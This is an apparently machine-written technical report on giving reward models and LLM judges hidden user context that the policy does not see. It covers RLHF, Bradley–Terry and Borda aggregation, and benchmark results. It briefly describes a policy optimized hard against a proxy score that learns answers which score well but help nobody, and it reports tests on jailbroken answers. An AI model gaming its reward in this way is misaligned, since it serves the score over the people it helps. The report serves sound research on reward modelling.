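# Giving a reward model hidden context that the policy does not see

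## What the grader sees and what the policy sees

Developers score language models' answers to compare models and to train them. Scoring by hand is slow and expensive, so a second model often does it. Developers can give this second model hidden context, which is information that the model being scored never gets, such as a description of the user, the purpose behind the request, a worked solution, or notes on what a good answer should contain.

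In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that answers, and the grader is whatever scores its answers. A grader with hidden context is much like a teacher marking an exam with the answer key. But unlike a student, who takes the exam once, a policy in training takes it many thousands of times, and the training process adjusts the policy after each round to raise its next marks.

### How a score trains a policy

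In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to earn higher rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the version for language models differs from the textbook one. The prompt is the whole situation the model responds to, the complete answer usually counts as a single action, and the model receives one score at the end.

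Suppose the policy writes four answers to one prompt and the grader gives them 4, 6, 7 and 7 points, for an average of 6. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes group-relative methods, which subtract this average from each score. The result, called the advantage, is how much better an answer did than the policy's average on the same prompt. The two answers with 7 points have an advantage of +1 and become more likely, the answer with 4 has an advantage of −2 and becomes less likely, and the answer with 6 gets no push either way. Every word of an answer receives the same advantage, whichever sentence earned the points.

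Lambert's formula for what training tries to maximise has a second term as well:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers. KL measures how far the policy π has drifted from π_ref, the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for what they want, and a policy optimized hard enough for the score finds answers that score well but help nobody.

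The score r(x, y) can come from a reward model, a language model that developers have trained to output a number for an answer. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label for the answer that a person or another model preferred. As Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain, the usual method assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores (the Bradley–Terry model):

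P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

If two responses have the same score, each has an even chance of being preferred. If their scores differ by 2, the higher-scored response has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels. According to Lambert, the reward model for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and the policy then trained against it on 31,000.

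A prompted judge needs no such training. Developers write the criteria into the prompt of an ordinary language model. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) divides judges into those that score one answer at a time, those that pick the better of two, and those that rank a list. According to the review in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), strong judges have agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases on general chat, but judges are also known to be swayed by the order of the answers and to favour their own writing. Prompted judges are convenient for hidden context because developers can simply add it to the prompt.

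The standard measure of a grader is pairwise accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which it picks the answer labelled as better. On RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark, the grader scores both answers and is correct if the labelled winner scores higher, as *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes. Random guessing would get 50%. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), the grader must find one correct answer among four, so random guessing would get 25%, and scores on the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

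Pairwise accuracy has three limits. It measures only which answer scores higher, while reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap. It also depends on the labels, which are unreliable for this kind of question. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, cite agreement of only about 65% between human annotators. Finally, the meaning of a high accuracy depends on which pairs are tested. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) counts nearly three quarters of RewardBench's pairs as tests of safety or reasoning, where the better answer seldom depends on who is asking, so a grader can do well on those pairs without any ability to judge which answer serves a particular user.

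### The cover letter

The running example is invented. Users paste in a letter and all write the same request, "please look at my cover letter". Of these users, 70% must send the letter today and want small fixes, while the other 30% have weeks and want a frank rewrite.

Write x for the part the policy sees, z for the hidden context and y for the policy's answer. For a user from the larger group, the two prompts look like this in short form:

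| | Policy's prompt | Grader's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Request (x) | "Please look at my cover letter", and the letter | The same request and letter |
| User profile and goal (z) | Nothing | "Careful writer, nervous about the application. Must send the letter today. Wants small fixes, no restructuring." |
| Answer (y) | The policy has yet to write it | The policy's full answer |
| Task | "Help the user." | "Score from 1 to 10 how well the answer serves this user." |

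For a user from the smaller group, only the second row changes, to "Has three weeks. Wants to hear what is wrong with the letter and to see it rewritten." A user profile is a text like this that describes a person's traits, situation, preferences and goals.

The grader's score is now r(x, z, y) instead of r(x, y). A reply that corrects two typos and tightens a sentence may score 9 if the user is in a hurry and 3 if the user has weeks to spare, while a reply that rewrites the whole letter may score the reverse. The policy has to write its reply without seeing z. It can learn only how common each kind of user is, p(today | x) = 0.7 and p(weeks | x) = 0.3, unless it uses its reply to ask how much time the user has.

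The notation follows Pitis and colleagues, who assume a prompt only partly states what the user intends and use the added context z to complete it. Cover letters are a mild case of this. The best reply to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the best reply to an etiquette question may depend on where the user lives.

The notation does not specify which models see z. If the developer puts the profile into both prompts, it is ordinary context, like the system prompts that companies already place before a conversation. It becomes hidden context when the developer withholds it from the policy, usually because the deployed model will not have it either.

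### Three places for hidden context, and one where it is missing

In the table, z is an input to the grader, where it changes what earns a reward. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (2026), for example, uses a score that depends on the user. A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on every aspect that matters to that user, rescales the points to between 0 and 1, and averages them to get the policy's reward. An answer that covers one aspect fully, one partly and one not at all earns 0.5.

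Developers can also put z in a simulated user, a language model that plays a person according to a profile and goals. In *PB-GRPO* (2026), the policy sees a persona and an opening line, while the simulated user also has a preference that it never states outright. The policy has at most eight rounds to infer the preference from tone, choice of topic and reactions. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) has a list of hidden intents and details, and reveals an item only when the policy's question matches it. For example, asking when the cover letter has to go out would get the answer "today", but asking about favourite fonts would get a reply such as "no particular preference". A simulated user thus lets the policy learn about z legitimately before it gives its final answer, which a score at the end does not allow.

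The third place for hidden context is the critic, a model used only during training that estimates the final score partway through an answer or conversation. Training subtracts this estimate from the actual final score, so a step's advantage depends on how well the policy was expected to do at that point. Venkatraman and colleagues show the critic a solved Sudoku grid while the policy fills in the cells. This leaves the grader's scoring unchanged and, under a condition they specify, makes the training signal less noisy without changing the policy's objective.

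These arrangements are easy to combine. One profile can drive the simulated user and also stand in the grader's prompt.

Far more often, the grader lacks the context too. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this "hidden context", which can cause confusion. They mean anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model's input includes requests and replies but not incomes, so it learns that information about the grant is unwelcome, and the assistant stops offering it to the students who need it.

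If the cover letter went through the same process, some labels would come from people in a hurry and others from people with time, but the reward model would not be given that information. So z can be missing from the policy alone or from both the policy and the grader. In the following chapters, "hidden context" has the narrower meaning of context that the grader has and the policy lacks.

### Where the idea comes from

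Privileged information is the research literature's general name for information available to one part of a learning system and withheld from another. The term goes back to Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory. *A new learning paradigm* (Vashist and Vapnik, 2009) traces the idea to the afterword of the second edition of one of his books, which called it "Learning Using Hidden Information". According to *Privileged Information for Data Clustering* (2013), Vapnik later changed "hidden" to "privileged" because the learner has the information during training but not at test time.

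Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, write the training data as triplets (x, x\*, y), where x\* is the privileged information and they use y for the correct label. In one of their examples, a rule predicts before an operation how the patient will be doing three weeks after it. Records of past patients also include complications during surgery and symptoms in the next two weeks. A new patient has no such records yet, so the finished rule cannot use this information, but it can help in finding the rule.

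The attraction was that a teacher could speed up learning. Vapnik and Izmailov compare two rates at which a learner's errors fall as examples accumulate. At the faster rate, about 320 examples reduce errors as much as 100,000 do at the slower one. An ideal teacher could move the learner from the slower rate to the faster one, and a real teacher, with explanations and pathologists' reports, may achieve part of that improvement.

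A related idea in robotics is the asymmetric actor-critic ("actor" is another word for the policy). A simulator provides the exact position of every joint and block, while a real robot relies on a camera. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) gave the simulator's full state to the critic and only images to the policy. The critic was needed only during training, and the trained policy could pick up, push and move blocks with a real robot arm without any training on real-world data.

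Their result is weaker evidence about missing information than it seems. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) objects that each image showed practically the whole workspace with nothing in the way. The policy had the facts, but in a form that was harder to read. A cover letter, by contrast, doesn't show when its author has to send it, however closely the policy reads it. Later work covers cases where the policy lacks information, and Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, extend the method from the simulator's full state to any signal that depends on that state.

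In work on language models, the privileged information moved to the grader. *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) uses Vapnik's term "privileged information" for reference solutions and marking guidelines that the grader gets and the models under test do not. Others now train models on the scores of such graders. For example, in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), the judge that supplies the reward reads human annotators' comments on the same task.

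The word stayed the same through these moves, but its meaning shifted. Vapnik's learner reads x\* during training, whereas a policy never reads z and receives only a number from the grader that does. Whether the policy can learn from that number depends a good deal on what z contains. The solution to a maths problem follows from the problem, so a policy that gets low marks for wrong answers can in principle learn to find the right ones from x alone. The deadline for the cover letter does not follow from the letter. A grader given the deadline will score each answer more accurately, but the policy still can't tell the two kinds of user apart. It might learn to ask, to write something that serves both, or to assume the user is in the 70%. When does extra knowledge in the grader improve the policy rather than just the score?

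## Why a score given without the user's context goes wrong

A grader that is given the cover letter and the request but no user profile has to score the reply based on an assumption about the user's deadline. If that assumption is wrong, the grader can give the worse reply the higher score. Further training doesn't fix this, because the deadline isn't in the grader's input.

### One request, several intents

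Pitis and colleagues explain the problem with a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen. A value judgment is basic if it is supposed to hold in every conceivable circumstance, and non-basic otherwise. Preferring a correct sum to a wrong one is close to basic, but preferring a light edit of a cover letter to a rewrite is non-basic, because a single fact about the user can reverse that preference. In many preference questions, perhaps most, annotators must make non-basic judgments without the facts that would settle them.

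Annotators who don't know the user's context have to imagine it. Suppose two annotators each independently picture a user, with a 70% chance of picturing one in a hurry and a 30% chance of picturing one who has weeks. Each then judges perfectly for the user they pictured. They agree if both picture the first kind (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or both picture the second (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), which is 58% of the time. They disagree the other 42% of the time, though neither has made a mistake. Pitis and colleagues cite 65% agreement for real annotators, which is not much higher than 58%. Careless annotators could also produce that rate, so it does not prove that missing context causes the disagreement.

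*Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked by hand for the causes of annotator disagreement, starting with 100 cases from each of two datasets. In some cases, the prompt was vague and the two answers reflected different but valid readings of it. In others, the annotators disagreed about length, format, or whether and how the model should have refused. A user profile could clarify the vague prompts and settle the disagreements about length and format. It would probably help less with refusals, where people also disagree about what a model should do regardless of who the user is.

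Vague requests are common in the tests that developers use. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) sampled 3,580 queries from five benchmarks and had GPT-4o label them. It labelled 76% as open-ended, 19% as subjective and 18% as missing essential information, with some queries given more than one label. Open-ended queries do not always depend on the user, but three language models all judged that 1,881 of the queries, just over half, needed more context. One of the paper's examples is "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness may suit most people but not someone with high blood pressure.

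When Malaviya and colleagues added context to such queries, agreement rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points among model judges and 3 to 5 among people, but much of the disagreement remained. The larger rise among models may come from their checking an answer against each stated requirement. Two judges can also agree and be wrong because they share a false assumption.

### What a wrong assumption costs

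Pitis and colleagues attach utility to the user's intent instead of to the prompt, to separate the loss caused by a wrong assumption from the loss caused by poor judgment. For a user with intent i, an answer y has utility u(i, y). Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model as before, with u(i, y) in place of the score r(x, y).

Because the prompt x states the intent only in part, it fits a whole distribution of intents, which context z narrows. The utility of an answer to the bare prompt is then an average over the contexts the prompt might have come from:

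u(x, y) = Σ_z p(z | x) · u((x, z), y)

Since only differences in utility affect preferences, let Δ be the true difference between two answers and Δ̂ the grader's estimate of it. Suppose the request really comes from one context, c, but the grader assumes another, ĉ. Its error is the distance between Δ_c and Δ̂_ĉ. Adding and subtracting Δ̂_c, the verdict the grader would give if it knew the true context, splits the error in two:

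Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ = (Δ_c − Δ̂_c) + (Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ)

The size of a sum is never more than the sum of the sizes, which gives the bound:

|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|

The first term on the right is the grader's error when it is given the true context. The second is how much its score changes between the true context and the assumed one.

In the cover letter example, suppose the user has weeks and wants a rewrite. Let Δ be the utility of the light edit minus the utility of the rewrite. The numbers are invented and on the Bradley–Terry scale, so each value of Δ also gives the probability that the user prefers the light edit.

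| | Light edit minus rewrite | Chance of preferring the light edit |
|---|---|---|
| True value for this user | −1.0 | 27% |
| Grader's verdict if it knows the user has weeks | −0.8 | 31% |
| Grader's verdict if it assumes the letter goes out today | +0.9 | 71% |

Without the profile, the grader's error is |−1.0 − 0.9| = 1.9, of which 1.7 comes from the wrong assumption and 0.2 from its judgment in the true context. Supplying the profile removes the 1.7, and the rewrite, instead of the light edit, then gets the higher score.

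The second term is zero whenever the verdict is the same in both contexts, so a profile does not help in scoring two answers to an equation if one of them is wrong. The bound also does not guarantee an improvement in every case. A grader that misread the profile and gave the light edit +1.5 would have an error of 2.5, which is worse than before. This matters in practice because Pitis and colleagues found that models sometimes ignore the context they get.

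The paper also derives a version of the bound for requests that could come from different kinds of users. In this version, the error comes from misjudging the answers within each context and misjudging how common each context is. The derivation treats a grader without context as if it averaged its verdicts over the contexts, weighting each by how common it assumes that context to be. An ordinary reward model never learns such weights explicitly, so the bound can help us reason about the error but doesn't measure it.

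Even a grader that judged perfectly and knew the exact proportion of each kind of user would be wrong about individuals. If the light edit is better by 1 for the 70% in a hurry and worse by 1 for the other 30%, the average difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. For a user who has weeks, the true difference is −1, so the average is off by 1.4. *MiCRo* (2025) proves a related result for reward models. If preferences come from a mixture of groups, a single Bradley–Terry model has an error that making the model richer cannot remove, and the lower limit on that error rises with the differences between the groups.

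An average over users might still be acceptable, because the policy can't see z either and training can't aim for anything better. But a reward model trained without context may not learn that average.

### Counting wins instead of utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on comparisons without the hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over the answers it could face. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer.

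Training stops when each answer's predicted wins against all the others add up to its observed wins, leaving aside a small penalty that keeps scores from growing without limit. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer that wins more often must end up with the higher score, whether it wins narrowly or by a wide margin.

Take two answers and two groups of users, each of whom always picks the answer they value more:

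| Users | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | B |
| All users | 0.36 on average | 0.70 on average | A wins 60% of comparisons |

The reward model scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, although B is worth almost twice as much to the average user. The 60% who prefer A barely care which answer they get, while the 40% who prefer B care a great deal. In the Pell Grant example, too, a small annoyance to many users affects the score more than a large benefit to a few.

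Borda count can rank the wrong answer first even when the majority prefers the right one. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, answer a is worth 10 to 60% of users and nothing to the rest, b is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and c is worth 2 to everyone. The average values are 6 for a, 2.8 for b and 2 for c. Answer a also beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, so the majority agrees with the averages. But b wins 90% of its comparisons with c and 40% of those with a, which gives it an average win rate of 65%, against 60% for a, so the reward model puts b first. This failure is well known in voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can pass over an option that beats every other one head-to-head.

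Hidden context is sometimes harmless. If it shifts the value of every answer by independent random amounts from the same distribution, ranking answers by how often they win comparisons generally gives the same order as ranking them by average utility. Ordinary inconsistency among annotators may come close to meeting this condition. A user's deadline does not meet it, because a deadline raises the value of one kind of reply and lowers the value of another.

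Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The hidden context here is the criterion behind each label. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed the criterion, since most prompts in the harmlessness part were meant to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested the trained reward models on pairs containing one safe answer and one "jailbroken" answer, which a chatbot had given when a trick prompt got it to comply with a harmful request.

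The reward model trained on harmlessness alone preferred the jailbroken answer in 4% of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness alone in 52%, and the one trained on the mixture in 25%. The same paper describes a partial remedy that needs no record of the context, which is to have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that something missing from the input affects the answer's value. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the rate of preferring jailbroken answers to 13% or 20%, depending on the variant. This helps avoid answers that are terrible under one criterion, but it doesn't determine which answer a particular user would prefer, so Pitis and colleagues argue for stating the context outright.

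### What comparisons leave out even when the context is there

Giving the reward model the user's context only partly fixes the problem. In the earlier example with answers A and B, a reward model that also receives each user's group as input learns that the first group always picks A and the second always picks B. Because each group always makes the same choice, the data would be the same whether the preferred answer's advantage were 0.1 or 1.

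Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A by 0.1 in true utility, and the other 40% prefer answer B by 1. If training gives both groups the same score gap, g, A leads by 0.6g − 0.4g = 0.2g when scores are averaged over all users. In true utility, A trails by 0.34 on average, since 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34. The grader ranks the two answers correctly for each user but puts the wrong one ahead on average, which matters if the policy has to choose one answer for everybody.

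No algorithm that uses only comparisons can always tell which of two answers is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two worlds in which answer a is always worth 0 and two contexts are equally common. In one world, answer b is worth 3 or −1 depending on the context, for an average of +1. In the other, it is worth 1 or −3, for an average of −1. Every comparison comes out the same in both worlds, even though b is better on average in the first and a is better in the second. Revealing the context wouldn't help, because the order of the two answers within each context is also the same.

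The difficulty shrinks if the policy can see which group a user belongs to. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user who prefer opposite answers, each valuing the preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0. A policy that treats both types the same averages 0.5, while one that knows the user's type can reach 1 using only the order of each type's preferences. When the context is hidden from the policy, it can't choose its answer by type, so the strength of each type's preference matters more.

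The noise in people's choices can show how strongly they prefer one option to another. If the 60% chose by the Bradley–Terry rule with the utilities in the table, they would pick A only 52% of the time, while the 40% would pick B 73% of the time. Given enough comparisons from each group, a reward model could infer utility gaps of 0.1 and 1 from these rates. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes the general point that many noisy comparisons known to come from one set of utilities would be enough to recover those utilities, up to a constant.

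Noise also softens the failure when the groups stay hidden. With these choice rates, A would win only 42% of the pooled comparisons, and the reward model would rightly put B first. A comes out ahead only if the larger group picks it more than about 83% of the time. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. They write β for how decisively users choose. If each user supplies a single comparison and utilities lie between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a distortion below

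(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 1 this is about 1.08, a small loss. It rises to about 2.5 at β = 5, where a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 more than 99% of the time. Standard preference training can do worse than this limit.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) doubt that developers can rely much on the noise in people's choices to measure how much a preference matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the choice rates are almost identical even though the stakes are very different. Real datasets also usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a rate. Their argument concerns one developer weighing improvements across prompts, but the same information is missing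 when a grader weighs one group of users against another.

They propose asking annotators directly how strong their preferences are. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less error than a model trained on plain comparisons. The payments were hypothetical, and a model trained on stated amounts has an obvious advantage in predicting them, but the result suggests that the amounts contain information that comparisons lack.

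Graded scores solve the averaging problem in principle. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to the utilities themselves learns the average utility of each answer, even if the context stays hidden. A prompted judge that scores answers from 1 to 10 already produces grades of a kind, but the scale is a problem. Whitfill and Slocum object that a 5 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times as good as a 1 out of 5, and a judge's 9 for a hurried user may not represent the same utility as its 9 for a user with weeks. Critics also object to average utility itself because it gives great weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

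### How specific the context should be

A developer who supplies context must choose how much to give. Pitis and colleagues describe two extremes. With no context, all the error comes from judging the answers from the prompt alone. At the other extreme, the context could read "The preferred response is [y]". The grader then has nothing to judge, but whoever writes the context has to come up with the best answer, which is what the policy was supposed to do.

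Useful context falls between the very specific and the very general. For the cover letter, "wants small fixes, no restructuring" nearly decides the score, but it applies only to this request. "A careful writer who is nervous about applications" applies to many of the same user's requests but doesn't tell the grader about the deadline. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth, so that as context becomes more specific, the judgment gets easier and the right context gets harder to obtain. Their experiments give this idea some support. They also suspect that a prompt has fewer possible contexts than possible answers. If so, annotators might make better use of their time by writing down the context than by ranking answers to a vague request.

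Developers can also have a language model write the context. Malaviya and colleagues had one write follow-up questions and sets of possible answers, which 251 people checked for 154 queries. They found about 76% of the questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. That is good enough for a test, where the user only has to be plausible, but a realistic deadline can still be wrong for the real person who needs a cover letter.

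## How much accuracy a user's profile and goals add

How much hidden context improves accuracy depends heavily on the test. A profile adds nothing when the better answer is the same for every user, but a grader without the profile can only guess when the answer depends entirely on the user. Pitis and colleagues measured both situations and found that the gain differed widely between them.

### Pairs that only the context can decide

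The main dataset, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), has over 20,000 samples arranged in pairs. Both samples in a pair have the same request and the same two answers, but their contexts differ in a way that reverses which answer is preferred. For example, one request asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first answer covers nutrition and the history of Hawaiian pizza, and the second covers sales and supply chains. A student in a nutrition class should prefer the first, while a student entering a business competition should prefer the second.

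Each context comes in two versions, a criterion and a scenario. The criterion states directly what matters, for example that the essay should use verified nutritional facts. The scenario describes the student's situation and leaves the grader to infer what matters. For the cover letter, "wants small fixes, no restructuring" is a criterion, while "must send the letter today" is closer to a scenario.

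GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and answers, then filtered out bad samples, leaving about 11,000 of 42,000 requests. The researchers judged 100 samples of each version without seeing the labels and agreed with 97% of the criterion labels and 95% of the scenario labels. They say the strict filtering also made the samples rather easy for anyone who has the context.

| Grader | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
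|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% and 50.0% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on RPR | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The first column is close to 50% by design, because each answer wins in one of the two contexts. The 40-point rise for GPT-4 Turbo measures how well it can apply a context, so developers shouldn't expect the same rise on ordinary requests. It scores 15 points lower with scenarios than with criteria because it has to infer, for instance, that a business competition calls for economic content. GPT-4 Turbo was also at a disadvantage because it scored each answer separately and the researchers broke ties at random, whereas they could calculate fractional scores for the Llama models.

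The fine-tuned model scored 98.5% and 96.2% on new requests, but GPT-4 Turbo produced the training and test samples by the same process. Multifaceted Bench is a better guide to the model's general ability because another team wrote its contexts. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy with context on that benchmark from 67.9% to 78.7%. So the model had learned to use context in general, though less well than the RPR results suggest. A small reward model, with 2 billion parameters, also learned to use context, rising from 76.1% to 96.8% on the criteria after similar training.

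### From one request to a whole user

Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write five one-paragraph user profiles, each of which applies to many requests. GPT-4 Turbo then played each user and chose the preferred answer to every test request. No people labeled answers for these profiles, so the experiment measures how closely a grader's choices match GPT-4 Turbo's.

The researchers also tested whether past choices could replace a ready-made profile. They showed GPT-4 Turbo between 2 and 32 of a user's earlier choices, each with the request and both answers, and had it write a profile from them. The table gives the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

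| User | No profile | Inferred from 2 choices | From 8 | From 32 | Original profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants precise facts and no padding | 78.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| Likes stories and metaphors | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| Wants practical, affordable solutions | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |
| Average of all five users | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |

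A profile raised accuracy by 27.5 points on average, and it helped most for users whose preferences the grader matched worst without one. Without a profile, the grader's choices already matched most of the first user's tastes, so the profile added 14 points. For the user who likes stories, the grader chose the wrong answer more than two times in three without a profile, and the profile added 50 points.

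The starting average is low partly because the researchers picked five profiles whose test labels differed from one another more than a fifth of the time. Accuracy for real users whose tastes were closer to the default would start higher and gain less.

Profiles inferred from two past choices gave about 40% of the original profiles' benefit, while eight choices gave 61% and 32 gave 85%. This is encouraging because few users will write a profile of themselves. But the conditions were favourable, because GPT-4 Turbo made the choices and real people choose less consistently. It also used the same prompt to write the original profiles and to infer the new ones.

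When GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers with the original profiles, it matched its own labels only 73.8% of the time. It had chosen the labels by comparing both answers and writing out its reasons, but as a grader it scored one answer at a time. A grader's accuracy can therefore depend on its grading method as well as the information it is given.

### Where added context did little or made grading worse

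Pitis and colleagues also added a one-line context to each category of RewardBench, where the better answer seldom depends on the user. The context for maths was that the response should be high quality and free of errors. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy barely changed, from 82.4% to 82.1%. Prometheus-2, a 7B grader trained to apply written criteria, fell from 77.8% to 75.5%. The fine-tuned model improved from 83.8% to 87.1%.

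These contexts mostly state what a competent grader would assume anyway, so the error bound in the previous chapter implies little gain from adding them. The flat result for GPT-4 Turbo is therefore weak evidence about whether user profiles help. The drop for Prometheus-2 still suggests that extra text in the prompt can make grading worse.

Graders also failed to fully follow instructions that contradicted their usual judgment. In one test, the context asked for bad examples and told the grader to rate poor responses higher. On the Preference Bench dataset, this instruction barely changed how often Llama 3 Instruct (8B) agreed with the original labels (88.3% without it, 86.5% with it). GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 85.4% to 30.9%, though fully following the instruction would have lowered it to about 15%. Even the fine-tuned model, which was nearly perfect on RPR criteria, agreed with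 51.8% of the original labels on another dataset, Chatbot Arena, where fully following the instruction would have meant about 23%.

No real user profile would ask for bad answers, but some users want things the grader would normally mark down, such as rough notes instead of polished paragraphs. A profile is most useful in these cases, and a grader that applies its usual standards anyway will misjudge answers for these users in particular.

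### When the context gives away the label

Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a request to two models and vote for the better answer. Its dataset doesn't record the reasons for their votes. Pitis and colleagues sampled 1,000 of these conversations and had GPT-4 write the missing context in two ways.

GPT-4 wrote the context in two ways. In the first, it saw the request and both answers, picked the answer it thought better, and wrote a criterion that would lead another judge to the same choice. In the second, it was told which answer the user had preferred and wrote the criterion the user had probably applied. The fine-tuned model scored 77.2% without context, 78.1% with the first kind and 90.9% with the second. The 0.9-point gain from the first kind amounts to nine conversations and could easily be chance. The second kind raised the score by 13.7 points.

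Part of the larger gain is label leakage, meaning that the context reveals the label the grader is supposed to predict. Suppose a user preferred the light edit of a cover letter to the rewrite. A model told this might write as context, "Corrects errors and keeps the original structure." A grader given that sentence will choose the light edit and match the label. The model would write the same sentence whether the user was in a hurry and wanted small fixes or had clicked the wrong button, and the grader's prediction would count as correct in both cases.

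A leak like this needs very little information, because the context only has to favour the right one of two answers. Almost any feature that one answer has and the other lacks is enough. The instructions to GPT-4 ruled out superficial criteria, such as the level of detail, and criteria that answered the request, but they couldn't prevent the leak. Some of the 13.7 points may still reflect what users wanted, but the experiment can't separate that part from the leak.

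The other version has a milder problem. GPT-4 chose its own favourite before writing the criterion, so the context gives the grader GPT-4's opinion rather than a fact about the user. Weak graders may benefit from that opinion. The base version of Llama 3 (70B), which has no instruction training, improved from 60.6% to 69.0% accuracy.

The remedy is to write the context from one set of the user's choices and test the grader on another, as in the experiment with inferred profiles. To measure how much a profile adds to accuracy, a developer should make sure its writer has not seen the label, and preferably not the test answers either.

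### Judges with context, answers without it

Malaviya and colleagues studied how context affects comparisons between models. They ran the comparisons without context, with their invented contexts shown only to the judges, and with those contexts shown to both the judges and the models that wrote the answers. Context shown only to the judges is hidden context as defined in this report. The table shows the percentage of wins for each model, and the remainder are ties.

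| Models compared | Judges | Nobody has context | Only judges have it | Judges and models have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o – Gemini 1.5 Flash | Models | 39 – 53 | 54 – 46 | 68 – 32 |
| | People | 40 – 49 | 41 – 51 | 53 – 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet – Llama 3.1 405B | Models | 47 – 47 | 45 – 55 | 75 – 24 |
| | People | 59 – 38 | 46 – 36 | 56 – 24 |
| Gemma 2 27B – Jamba 1.5 Large | Models | 55 – 39 | 47 – 53 | 64 – 36 |
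| | People | 39 – 54 | 37 – 50 | 49 – 34 |

When only the judges had context, the leading model changed in all three comparisons according to the model judges, though one had started as a near tie, and in none according to the human judges. When the answering models also had the context, the human judges' verdict changed in two of the three comparisons. The human results are less precise because people judged only 100 queries per comparison, while the model judges had 1,881.

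Part of the difference may come from model judges tending to check each stated requirement, which Malaviya and colleagues suggest magnifies small gaps between answers. Model judges almost stopped declaring ties once they had context, while human judges declared more ties in two of the three comparisons when they had context that the answering models did not see.

The rise in agreement described in the previous chapter covers both arrangements with context. With hidden context alone, agreement rose by 8 to 11 percentage points among model judges and 3 to 5 among people, and the human increase was not statistically significant. Agreement is the share of judgments that match the majority, so three judges who split two to one already count as 66% agreement.

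The changes in ranking may depend on the imaginary users, whose details GPT-4o picked and the answering models did not see. The win rates measure which model's default answers happened to suit these users. A different set of users could produce a different winner, so a ranking made with hidden context is representative only to the extent that the profiles are.

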